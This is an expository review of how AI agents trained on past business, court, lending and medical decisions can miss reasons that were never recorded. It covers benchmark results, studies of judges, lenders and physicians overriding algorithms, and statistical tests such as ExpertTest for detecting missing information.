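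The wording of the questions encouraged that suspicion. The outage question is about what "actually drove the decision" and lists five possible causes: requirements, pricing, an incident, a competitor or the budget. Timing, the reason recorded in the sales system, is not on the list, so an agent can rule it out from the question alone. An agent that learns from thousands of old deals gets no such hint. On the other hand, 13 of 36 may understate how often agents identified the outage, because a run with the right cause but the wrong ticket counted as a failure.

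All the results come from one generated firm. The remarks are also artificial. Each comes at the end of a call that is otherwise about something else, and its wording is the same in every firm the software generates. People in real calls rarely state a reason so completely in one sentence, so real calls might be harder to interpret. But the relevant calls might also be easier to find if the rest of the conversation is about the same problem.

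### When nobody recorded the conversation

The evidence for every question in this benchmark is in systems the agent can read, so Gruenbaum and colleagues score an abstention as wrong. If the customer had mentioned the outage only in a hallway, the sales system would still list "timing" as the reason, and no search would reveal the real cause. The right answer would be that the records do not show why the customer declined. Under this scoring, an agent can never score lower by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know.

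The published counts still give some idea of what agents do when they don't find the evidence. Without code, GPT-6 Astra failed 11 runs and abstained in five of them. None of those abstentions were on the two hardest questions, where it failed all six runs, so on the other six questions it either answered correctly or declined to answer. With code, it abstained in five of its six failures on the same six questions. Claude Fable 5.1 never abstained, although it failed three runs on the questions about calls when it could run code.

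GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on those six questions is close to what a company would want when the conversation that settled a decision left no record. This is weak evidence, though, because there were few runs and the questions hinted that the obvious record was wrong. The same model answered the two hardest questions wrongly every time. A loss reason picked from a list could mislead a model in the same way, because it looks like an answer.

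### Guidance drawn from experts' behaviour

A model's account of why experts act as they do can still be useful, sometimes more so than the experts' own. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) studies tacit knowledge, know-how that people find hard to put into words. It uses 700 excerpts from online maths lessons for children in the first to fifth grade. Each excerpt ends with a pupil's mistake and comes with two replies, one from an inexperienced tutor and one from an experienced teacher.

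The excerpts come from *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (2023), for which four experienced teachers helped describe how they decide on a reply. Their account has three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the teachers' thinking. The guide Cho's team used has eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort and asking questions that lead them to the right answer.

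In the experiment, 456 people who had never tutored maths read one of several guides, or none, then each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below the experienced teachers'.

| Guide the novices read | Gap to the teachers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| The teachers' own account | 0.43 |
| Written by the model without the conversations | 0.48 |
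| Written from the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Written from the conversations, with no limit on steps | −0.09 |

With the last guide, the gap was 0.517 points smaller than with the teachers' own account. Most of the reduction was in caring, where the difference was 0.818 points. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. About 60 percent of replies by novices who had read this guide began with a phrase such as "Great job", compared with about 40 percent for the guide the model wrote without conversations.

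The format of the guides seems to matter. When the model had to keep to three steps, as the teachers' account did, its guide was no better than theirs. The teachers' account is also mostly a list of options, which a beginner may find harder to use than an instruction to start by acknowledging the pupil's effort. But format is not the whole explanation, because the guide the model wrote freely without the conversations also did no better than the teachers' account.

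Cho and colleagues also had GPT-4o write replies using different guides. Replies written with general tips from two university teaching websites had overall scores that were not significantly different from those written with the guide based on conversations. The conversation-based guide led to higher scores for usefulness but no higher scores for caring. The model's ability also mattered. When the researchers repeated this test with Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model, the teachers' own account worked better than anything the model extracted.

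GPT-4o both wrote the guides and scored the replies, so its scores could have favoured its own advice. The main findings held when Grok, a model from another company, did the scoring. Ratings from eight experienced tutors also agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (rank correlation 0.71).

None of this tests whether the guide gives the teachers' real reasons. A teacher may praise a pupil out of habit, or because replies in the research project were supposed to be caring as well as useful. Novices who copied the praise would get the same scores either way. The experiment shows that the guide is good advice, but the paper's title makes a stronger claim.

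The teachers also had no private knowledge of the pupils. The project gave them the excerpts and asked them to improve the tutor's reply. Apart from their own experience, they had only the text, which the model also had. That experience influenced all their replies, so 320 examples could reveal much of it. By contrast, only some customers have been promised something, so more examples cannot make up for a promise missing from the record.

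The choice of test cases also made the record more complete. Of the 280 conversations set aside for testing, only 122 stated the maths problem clearly. Cho and colleagues scored only these, because the other 158 did not contain enough information to work out what the pupil had been asked. This is reasonable for comparing guides, but it excluded the more than half of cases that lacked an important part of the context. The researchers name sales and negotiation, where expert behaviour is harder to observe, as areas for future study.

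### Support work by text chat

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that software suggesting replies helped customer-support staff who work by text chat resolve more problems per hour, with the largest gains among less experienced workers. One explanation is that the chat log contains most of the interaction, because the customer and the support worker communicate only in writing and the log keeps every message. If good workers ask for the right detail early, the log will show the question, the answer and what followed.

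This explanation fits the tutoring results too, but a chat log leaves out some of the work. A support worker may look up an account or ask a supervisor whether a refund is allowed. Software trained on chats could learn to diagnose a common fault and still have no basis for deciding on a refund.

The support workers could also ignore the software's suggested replies when they had context the software lacked. Some of the productivity gain may therefore depend on people filling in what the record left out. An agent that sends its own replies would not have that help, so the productivity figures do not measure how well it would do.

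Agents can fail even when the record is complete. In the Era by Eon experiment, the systems contained all the evidence, but six of the 12 agents still failed at least 10 of their 12 runs on the questions about calls. The deciding sentence was in one of thousands of calls, and the agents had to realise that they should look for it. In a tutoring excerpt or a support chat, the model is given most of the relevant text, which may explain the better results just as well as completeness does. The studies also differ in their tasks, models and scoring, and none compares the same decisions with and without the part of the conversation that settled them.

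## Whether the unrecorded part of a decision is information, error or favour

An agent loses something by ignoring an unrecorded reason only if the reason was worth following. The discount example assumes it was, because the director learned about real promises from the phone calls. But the same 1,000 records could come from a director who decides by mood, or from one who approves whatever her friends in sales bring her. The majority imitator would disagree with the director 300 times in each case.

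If the calls contained knowledge, those disagreements are mistakes, and the company should give the agent the missing fact or leave such requests to a person.

If the director decided by mood, the company has no reason to copy her individual decisions. This kind of inconsistency is common in criminal courts. According to Mullainathan, different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and a single judge varies from day to day. The majority imitator would at least treat customers of the same size alike, while the rate-matching imitator would reproduce the inconsistency, approving one of two identical requests and refusing the other.

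If she was doing favours, an agent that learned her real reason would be worse for the company than one that missed it. But missing it does not remove all of the favouritism. If her friends mostly served large customers, the majority imitator would learn from those favours to give every large customer a discount.

A single person's decisions can mix information, error and favour. For example, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) found in *Auditing for Human Expertise* that emergency physicians seem to use information that a risk score lacks, even where the score is arguably more accurate than they are.

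### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers try to separate knowledge from error by checking how decisions turned out, but past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. This is called the *selective labels* problem. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them, and a court learns how a defendant behaves after release only if a judge releases them.

Suppose 100 loan applicants look identical in the record. A loan officer interviews them all and approves 50, of whom 5 default. The table shows two situations that would leave the same records.

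| | She learned something in the interviews | She chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults among the 50 she approved | 5 | 5 |
| Defaults among the 50 she refused, had she approved them | 20 | 5 |
| Defaults if she had approved all 100 | 25 | 10 |

A model trained on the approved loans will predict that 10 percent of such applicants default. If she did learn something from the interviews, a company that trusts the model and approves everyone will get 25 defaults instead of the 10 it expects. Anyone who assumes that the refused applicants resembled the approved ones will also underestimate what she learned, because they will conclude that she turned away 45 good customers for nothing. Assuming that all 50 would have defaulted leads to an overestimate.

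Assigning applicants to officers at random makes it possible to estimate how many refused applicants would have defaulted. Suppose a second officer receives 100 applicants drawn at random from the same pool, approves them all, and sees 25 default. The first officer's applicants would have defaulted at about the same rate, so about 20 of the defaults would have come from the 50 she refused, compared with 5 from the 50 she approved. Her refusals therefore reflected knowledge. If only 10 of the second officer's borrowers had defaulted, her refusals would have been no better than chance.

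Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, work out the error that arises when researchers compare a judge with an algorithm using only the defendants whom judges released:

apparent gap = true gap + (risk of everyone the algorithm would release − risk of those among them whom judges released).

The gap is the judge's rate of bad outcomes minus the algorithm's. If judges tend to detain people who really are riskier, the term in brackets is positive and the judge looks worse than she is. If they tend to detain safer people, the term is negative and she looks better than she is.

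This error can determine the whole result. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants.

### Judges who override a risk score

Bail judges decide whether defendants go home or stay in jail until their trial. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions of what defendants would do if released. They used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to deal with the missing outcomes for jailed defendants. In one simulation, the algorithm's choices reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. If judges had useful information that the algorithm lacked, it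 helped their decisions less than their errors hurt them.

Angelova and colleagues examined judges who see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. Their 2025 journal article covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The algorithm scored each defendant from recorded facts such as age and earlier arrests. Judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

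The court ran day and night, with judges taking turns. Which judge a defendant got was therefore close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate how the algorithm would have done:

1. Take all defendants with a risk score at or below some cutoff. For each judge, calculate what share of them she released, and how many of those missed a court date or were arrested again.
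2. Draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent. This estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below the cutoff went free, which is what the algorithm would have done.
3. Repeat this for other cutoffs, to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate found among the judges.
4. Compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, so that a lenient judge does not look unskilled merely because she releases more people.

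Judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. An estimated 69 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although the margin of error on that figure is wide. Luck does not explain all the differences between judges, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

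The estimated misconduct rate if everyone were released was 14.7 percent, compared with 15.9 percent among the defendants judges did release. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, so the other 17 percent would have had a rate of only about 9 percent. That estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that a model trained on released defendants would overestimate the risk of detained ones. In the lending example, informed refusals had the opposite effect.

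### What happens when a model copies good and bad judges

Angelova and colleagues then did something close to behavioral cloning. They divided the judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group by how likely each judge was to do worse than the algorithm. For each group, they trained a model to predict the judges' release decisions from the facts the algorithm used, and estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the model's predictions had replaced the judges' decisions.

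The two models performed almost identically, both slightly worse than the original algorithm. The model that copied the low-skill judges did better than the judges themselves. Their misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's, and their predictable use of the recorded facts accounted for only 0.7 of those points. The high-skill judges' rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, so the model that copied them lost their advantage.

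A company that trained an agent only on its best decision-makers might gain very little, because skilled and unskilled judges in these data used the recorded facts in much the same way. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in the weight the two groups gave to any single fact. The groups differed in the part of their decisions that the recorded facts did not explain.

Much of this other information was in writing. Judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a report that included details the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless or might threaten a witness. Low-skill judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings from the officer who prepared the report. But adding these details to the models only modestly changed how well they performed, and the estimates were imprecise. Most of the gap between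 the two groups remains unexplained.

Some of the low-skill judges' errors came from events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges showed no detectable reaction. An agent with access to a judge's recent caseload could learn this pattern and predict her decisions more accurately, but copying it would make the agent's own decisions worse.

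A judge who does worse than an algorithm at preventing misconduct might be pursuing a different goal. The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they could still care more about violence than missed court dates, or want to treat racial groups equally. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. More accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities. Few office decisions have a goal this narrow. A director might weigh revenue against a customer's goodwill, which would make the same comparison harder to interpret.

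### Hard and soft information in lending

Economists who study lending distinguish between hard and soft information. Hard information, such as a borrower's payment history, is quantitative and easy to store, and it means the same thing regardless of who collected it (Liberti and Petersen, 2019, *Information*). Soft information, such as a loan officer's impression that a borrower is honest, is difficult to put into numbers and depends on personal contact and context. Work records hold mostly hard information.

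Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested what lenders' discretion adds to a credit model. They studied 428 companies that let business customers pay later and used a credit-scoring platform that recommended a credit limit for each customer. They randomly chose half of these lenders and gave them a slider for adjusting the limit to reflect their expertise and private information. After the change, departures from the recommendations grew 18 percent more among the lenders with the slider than among the others.

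Lenders with the slider had better results in later payments and credit scores when the customers were private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for other private firms or for public ones. The platform's model apparently already extracted much of what a lender might know about a private firm that posts online.

Where several lenders competed for a customer, those with the slider did worse on credit risk but gained more sales. They may have accepted the risk to win business. An evaluation based only on late payments would count this as an error, although the company's owners might approve of it. Costello and colleagues could not observe the lenders' motives, and the experiment was too short to show long-run effects. Costello served on the advisory board of the company that runs the platform.

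*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports an experiment in which car loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2 percent more profit than those approved by people and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people fell behind as loans became riskier and more complex. This does not contradict the slider experiment, which let people adjust a model's recommendations and did not compare them with a model working alone.

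*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) finds knowledge, error and favour in the loan decisions of one small-business lender in China. An AI model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend and on what terms. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on 18,490 loans from 2024 with an estimate of what the profit would have been on the AI's terms.

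On average, the officers' changes reduced profit by about 0.5 percent of the amount lent, because a few very large losses outweighed the gains on the 52 percent of loans where the changes increased profit. The researchers then looked for circumstances associated with better or worse results. The officers' written comments gave the researchers an unusual view of soft information, such as a son's willingness to help repay his father's loan. The table converts the reported effects into percentage points of the amount lent.

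| Circumstance | Associated change in profit |
|---|---|
| Officer used soft information | +0.2 to +0.9 |
| Personal connections or pressure to meet targets | −0.6 to −1.1 |
| Complex application | −0.7 to −1.4 |
| Busy period or just before dinner | −0.2 to −0.4 |

These associations do not prove causation. The estimate of the AI's profit also has a weakness, because the AI recommended refusing 61 percent of the loans but the researchers calculated its profit as if it had made those loans on the terms it listed. The conclusions held when they instead assumed that the money would have earned the average interest rate on other loans. They also had no data on applicants whom officers refused, so they could not measure the benefit when an officer learned in an interview that a promising applicant was dishonest and turned him down.

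### Overrides in other kinds of work

Studies of other jobs also give mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li's finding that hiring managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires. They also cite work on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in which many doctors who departed from treatment guidelines chose no better than at random. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, possibly because they know more.

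A software fault at a hotline for reports of child abuse caused the screening tool to show staff wrong risk scores for some calls. Chouldechova (2022) and her co-authors used these calls to check whether staff override the tool more often when its score is wrong. An earlier analysis of the fault found that in many such cases staff overrode the tool appropriately. This is good evidence that staff drew on knowledge of their own, because they could not have corrected the errors by following the displayed score. But the tool was malfunctioning, and people may find it easier to notice a fault than to improve on the scores of a tool that is working as intended.

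Parole officers can also change the level of supervision that a risk score recommends. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, used the random assignment of officers and found that people whom officers moved to stricter supervision reoffended less. The officers may have recognised who needed it, or stricter supervision might reduce reoffending for anyone, in which case the officers could have got this result without private information.

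How an organisation asks people to use their discretion may also affect the quality of their decisions. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by information systems researcher Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. If instructions have this effect, two sets of records from the same officers could differ in how much knowledge their overrides contain, depending on the instructions they were given.

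### When a relationship is the true cause

A favour can cause an approval without being a reason to repeat it. Suppose an agent with access to the director's calendar learned to approve requests from the salespeople she has lunch with. If she was doing them favours, the agent would have found something close to the true cause, and its predictions would hold up even when customer sizes changed, but the company would have automated her favouritism.

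People learn things through relationships, so leaving out everything to do with them would go too far. Chen and colleagues count a referral from an existing client or an acquaintance of the officer as soft information, but a personal connection between the officer and the borrower as a conflict of interest, since it may make the officer lenient. Their measures of soft information were associated with higher profits, and their measures of connections with lower profits. A single field for "knows the customer" would combine the two, so an agent could not tell from it whether the officer had learned something or owed someone a favour.

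To separate them, a company could ask whether it would make the same decision if a stranger had brought the same facts. The promise in the discount example passes this test. The director heard about it from a colleague, but the company would owe the discount no matter who had told her. A friendship with the account manager fails, because no other fact supports the discount.

The test is harder to apply when the written reason is unreliable. An officer who wants to help a friend can write a convincing comment about the friend's loyal customers. Favours can affect hard information too. A presentation of *Rise of the Machines* cites earlier research showing that loan officers have incentives to manipulate the recorded figures to get applications approved.

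Self-protection is another real influence on decisions that a company may not want an agent to copy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a period when bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 percent. Albright attributes this to judges expecting less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the same decision. An agent that learned from these decisions would copy the effect of the judges' fear of blame, even though it has no reason to fear blame itself.

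Whether a motive counts as improper depends on what the organisation wants. The lenders who accepted riskier customers to increase sales may have been doing their job. But a loan officer who approves a weak application to meet a weekly target benefits herself at the company's expense, even though the company set the target.

Changing incentives can change the mix of information, error and favour in decisions. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began explicitly considering default rates when evaluating its loan officers. Soft information was then associated with larger gains than before, and personal connections did less damage, but complexity and fatigue did more. An agent trained on all of that year's approvals would learn from decisions made under both sets of incentives, and might have only the date of each loan to tell them apart.

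## Tests that show a set of records is missing reasons

Before a company trains an agent on old decisions, it can test whether the records contain the reasons for them. Some tests need only the records, while others also need data on how the cases turned out or time from the people who made the decisions.

### Identical cases with different decisions

The simplest test works on the records alone:

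1. List the fields the agent will read, as they stood just before each decision.
2. Group the cases in which all these fields are the same.
3. Within each group, count how often two cases received different decisions.

In the discount example, the only field is customer size, so all 500 large customers form one group. If two of them are drawn at random, there is about a 48 percent chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) that the director approved one and refused the other. For small customers the chance is 32 percent. No fixed rule based on size could produce these differences, so something outside the record influenced her.

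But the count shows only that decisions vary, not whether a hidden reason or noise causes the variation. A director who decided by mood would produce the same percentages. Alur and colleagues mention research in which judges gave juveniles longer sentences after unexpected losses by Louisiana State University's football team. Such judges would treat identical cases differently, even though the files would lack nothing worth recovering.

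A low count can also be misleading. If the company forgets to exclude the exception code that staff enter after each approval, no group contains both decisions, so the records look complete.

Matching also gets harder as the number of fields grows. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) grouped 2,893 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract by nine recorded facts. Each fact had only a few possible values, but the patients still fell into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. In each group, the researchers checked whether physicians had tended to hospitalise the patients who turned out to need it. With 669 tests at the usual 5 percent level, about 33 could come out positive by chance. Correcting for this makes it hard to tell for which patients the physicians knew more than the recorded facts.

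Larger groups make the statistics easier but weaken the conclusion. When the researchers grouped patients by a risk score calculated from the nine facts, the physicians' decisions still predicted who would need care for most scores. This shows that the physicians knew something the score didn't capture, but they might have learned it from the nine facts.

The 2024 paper proposes a compromise, which is to form groups in which no model of a chosen type can predict the outcome any better. For every such model f, the covariance between its prediction f(X) and the outcome Y within a group S, a measure of how much they vary together, must be close to zero:

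|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α.

The researchers used decision trees with at most three levels to reduce more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups. If physicians' decisions still predict outcomes within a group, they reflect something the trees missed. This could be an unrecorded fact or a pattern in the recorded facts that is too complex for a small tree.

### ExpertTest

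To separate hidden information from noise, a test has to use outcomes. Alur and colleagues published such a test, ExpertTest, in 2023. Its null hypothesis, the assumption it tries to disprove, is that the decision D and the outcome Y are independent given the recorded features X:

H₀: Y ⊥ D | X.

If the decision-maker used only the recorded features, or was otherwise influenced only by her mood, her decision gives no further information about the outcome to someone who already knows those features. It does give further information if she used an unrecorded fact that bears on the outcome.

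The test has five steps:

1. Pair up the cases, starting with the two whose recorded features are most alike, until there are L pairs. No case may appear in two pairs.
2. Count the errors in the real data, meaning the decisions that did not fit the outcome.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two decisions and leave the outcomes where they are. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step K times, to get K resampled datasets.
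5. Calculate the share of resampled datasets with fewer errors than the real one, breaking ties at random. The p-value is roughly this share, with 1/(K + 1) added because the number of resamples is limited.

If H₀ is true and the two cases in each pair match exactly, each decision could equally have been made for the other case, so swapping the decisions within pairs does not systematically change the number of errors. If swapping nearly always adds errors, the decision-maker probably knew something about the two cases that the record does not contain.

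In the discount example, the outcome could be whether the company owed the customer a discount. Suppose auditors later establish this for ten pairs of large customers. In each pair, the director approved one request and refused the other, and the company owed a discount only to the customer she approved. Swapping the two decisions in any pair then creates two errors. A resample does as well as the director only if all ten coins come up tails, so that no pair is swapped. The probability of this is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

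The table shows how the evidence weakens if she is right about fewer of the ten pairs.

| Pairs the director got right | Share of resamples that do at least as well |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 (0.1%) |
| 9 | 11 in 1,024 (1.1%) |
| 8 | 56 in 1,024 (5.5%) |
| 7 | 176 in 1,024 (17%) |
| 5 | 638 in 1,024 (62%) |

A director who decided by mood would get about five of the ten pairs right. So would one who favoured her friends' customers, as long as those customers were no more likely than others to be owed a discount.

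A company would need to match more than ten pairs to get ten like these. Swapping changes the number of errors only if both the decisions and the outcomes in a pair differ. The director makes different decisions for the two customers in about 48 percent of randomly drawn pairs of large customers, so the auditors would have to check about 21 pairs.

### How poor matches cause false alarms

Pairs in real records often match only approximately. Suppose a company pairs a customer who spends $90,000 a year with one who spends $60,000, and the director approves the first because that customer spends more. If bigger spenders are also more likely to be owed a discount, her decisions will fit the outcomes better than swapped decisions would, even though she used only the record.

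Alur and colleagues prove a limit on how often this can happen. If H₀ is true, the probability that the test nevertheless gives a result at level α is at most

α + (1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ) + 1/(K + 1).

The first term is the error rate the user has chosen, often 0.05. The last term is small when there are many resamples. The middle term comes from inexact matches. A fair coin is the right way to decide whether to swap an exactly matched pair, but an inexact match would need a biased coin, and ε is the largest such bias among the L pairs.

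The middle term grows quickly with the number of pairs. With ε = 0.01, it is about 0.10 for 10 pairs and 0.63 for 100. In one simulation, a forecaster used only three recorded features, so the test should have found nothing. When the researchers forced all 500 cases into 250 pairs, the test gave a false alarm every time.

The test can miss real knowledge if it uses too few pairs. The researchers simulated an expert who was right about 70 percent of pairs in which the recorded features were useless. The test detected the expertise about half the time with 20 pairs and about 80 percent of the time with 40. A negative result from a few dozen cases is therefore weak evidence that the records are complete.

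ExpertTest also works poorly on records with many fields, because close matches become rare. For such data, Alur and colleagues suggest training one model to predict the outcome from the recorded features and another to predict it from the features and the decision, then comparing the two on new cases. If the second model predicts better, the decisions probably contain information that the recorded features lack, but this comparison does not give an equally clear p-value.

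### Emergency physicians and a risk score

The researchers applied ExpertTest to 3,617 patients who came to one of three US hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with bleeding in the digestive tract. An emergency physician decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. The recorded features were the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, including blood pressure, pulse and liver disease. The outcome was whether the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days.

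The researchers made 1,000 resamples for each number of pairs. All pairs matched exactly except 265 of the 1,808 in the last row. In the table, a pair is informative if swapping its decisions would change the number of errors. Physicians got such a pair right if they admitted the patient who had a bad outcome and sent home the one who did not.

| Pairs | Informative pairs | Physicians right | p-value |
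|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | below 0.001 |

Only 44 of the 1,000 exactly matched pairs provided any evidence, because in most pairs the physicians admitted both patients or the two had the same outcome. The physicians were right about 42 of the 44. Poor matches cannot explain this result, and it is strong evidence that the physicians used something beyond the nine inputs.

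Yet the score was arguably more accurate. Physicians admitted 86 percent of patients, but about 42 percent had an outcome that justified admission, so 55 percent of the physicians' decisions were correct. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60 percent of patients, and admitting those with a score above 7 would have been correct for 79 percent. The best approach depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Physicians admitted 99 percent of the patients who had a bad outcome, compared with 98 percent for the lower cutoff and 73 percent for the higher one.

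The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Accuracy counts every unnecessary admission as an error, and cautious physicians made many. ExpertTest compares pairs of patients with the same recorded features, and when physicians sent only one of the two home, they usually chose the right one. They may have asked whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. The score doesn't include this, and the hospital's records may not mention it.

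A simulation in the same paper shows that even a poor forecaster can have useful private information. The simulated expert's squared error was twice the algorithm's (2.67 compared with 1.33), but ExpertTest detected the expert's extra information in 94 percent of the simulated datasets. When the researchers added that information to the recorded features, the test gave a positive result in only 3 percent.

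The hospital result applies only to the nine inputs, not to everything the hospital stored. Some of what the physicians knew could have been in a free-text note. Likewise, a company that runs the test on five fields of a form should check its other systems before concluding that nobody wrote the reason down.

### When the decision changes the outcome

ExpertTest assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome. This is roughly true when a physician judges how ill someone already is, but many office decisions are meant to change the outcome. Suppose the company in the discount example used "the customer left within a year" as the outcome. If refusing a discount drives customers away, even a director who decided by coin toss would appear to know who was going to leave.

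In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to this situation and ran it on advisers' work records from Georgia State University. In a trial of a new advising programme, advisers logged each meeting with a student and chose from a list of 20 actions, such as correcting a schedule or recommending career counselling. After removing incomplete data, the researchers had 3,507 meetings with 424 students. They paired students with similar backgrounds at enrolment, swapped the records of who had received an action, and checked whether the real records predicted grades or re-enrolment better than the swapped ones.

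They ran each test in both directions, because advisers may help the students who are most at risk. Those students can do worse than others even if the help works. Five actions gave significant results after a correction for multiple tests:

| Action | Outcome it went along with | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a degree plan | Higher grades | 0.040 |
| Schedule an appointment | Lower grades | 0.040 |
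| Correct a schedule | Lower grades | 0.050 |
| Address problems with progress | Lower grades | 0.050 |
| Recommend a schedule | Re-enrolment next term | 0.040 |

These five made up 67 percent of the actions advisers took. But Schechtman and colleagues prove that such data alone cannot show that an adviser used private knowledge well, because different causes could produce the same data. A positive result means that the action changed the outcome, that the adviser acted on something outside the recorded features, or both.

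Schedule advice could be linked to re-enrolment simply because students who plan to come back are more likely to ask for a schedule. The matching also used only what the university knew at enrolment, plus the current semester. It left out last term's grades, which the university records, so an adviser who reacted to those grades could have produced a positive result.

The researchers examined the advisers' written comments to choose between these explanations. The comments showed that advisers responded to students' personal circumstances, money problems and engagement with their studies. One student had a medical condition that made long walks difficult, so the adviser planned a schedule with classrooms close together. The comments support the idea that advisers used private knowledge, but they include only what advisers chose to write down.

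Statisticians have also developed general tests for hidden confounders. *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (2022) describes a test that requires data on the same variables from several settings, such as a company's branches. It assumes that the processes behind decisions and outcomes vary independently across settings, so that a hidden confounder can produce statistical links that would otherwise be absent. The test becomes less sensitive as the number of recorded confounders grows, and the paper advises caution in high-stakes uses. For data from a single setting, *Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares the coefficients from two kinds of regression. With unlimited data, these should agree only if there is no hidden confounder. Neither test would reveal a reason that influenced decisions but not outcomes.

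### Practical checks

A company can also run more direct checks for missing reasons. The table shows which ones researchers have tried on work records.

| Check | What it requires | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases that refer to a conversation | Comments or e-mails | Proposal |
| Approvals dated before their documents | Reliable timestamps | Proposal |
| Differences between randomly assigned reviewers | Random assignment, preferably with outcomes | Tested on court records |
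| Adding call transcripts for a sample | Recorded calls | Proposal; a related method tested on other data |
| Changing one field and asking the decision-maker | Her time | Proposal; similar queries tested in simulations |
| Interviews about a random sample | People who remember the cases | Tested on software bug records |
| Comparing offline and live accuracy | A trained agent and a reviewer | Proposal for offices; tested in simulations |

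Searching the text of the records for phrases such as "as discussed", "per our call" or "as agreed" finds cases where people talked. Someone then has to read a sample, because a conversation about delivery dates, for example, may have had nothing to do with the approval. The count is a minimum, since most people who have talked to a colleague don't mention it in a form. Comments may also be rare. Georgia State's advisers wrote 1,888 comments on 5,269 meetings, so at least 64 percent of the meetings had no comment to search.

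A **timing test** compares the time of each decision with the time each supporting document entered the system. If a manager approved a purchase at 10:02 and the contract arrived at 16:40, she did not base her decision on the contract in the file. She may have seen a draft or heard about it from a colleague. The test produces false alarms when staff upload documents in batches or correct dates later. Bug databases have the same problem, and Aranda and Venolia recommend software that recognises and ignores bulk edits. They also suggest studying how an organisation normally works to find out whether most of its coordination leaves a trace.

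**Random assignment.** If a company assigns requests to reviewers at random, each reviewer gets a similar mix. Large differences in their approval rates then show that decisions depend on who makes them, but this may only mean that one reviewer is stricter, not that anyone used unrecorded information. Equal rates also prove little, because two reviewers could each approve 40 percent of requests for different reasons. Random assignment revealed more in studies of bail judges, which also had data on outcomes. It can also remove the knowledge a company is looking for. If account managers phone only the director they know, requests assigned to other directors arrive without that context.

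**Call transcripts.** To find out whether calls contain the missing reason, a company can transcribe them for a sample of requests and see whether they improve predictions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, provide a way to measure this. They define the extra value of a signal V for an agent that makes decisions D as

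R(D and V) − R(D),

where R is the average payoff of someone who makes the best possible use of the information in brackets. To estimate it, they train one model on the decisions alone and another on the decisions and the signal, choose the best action according to each, and compare the payoffs.

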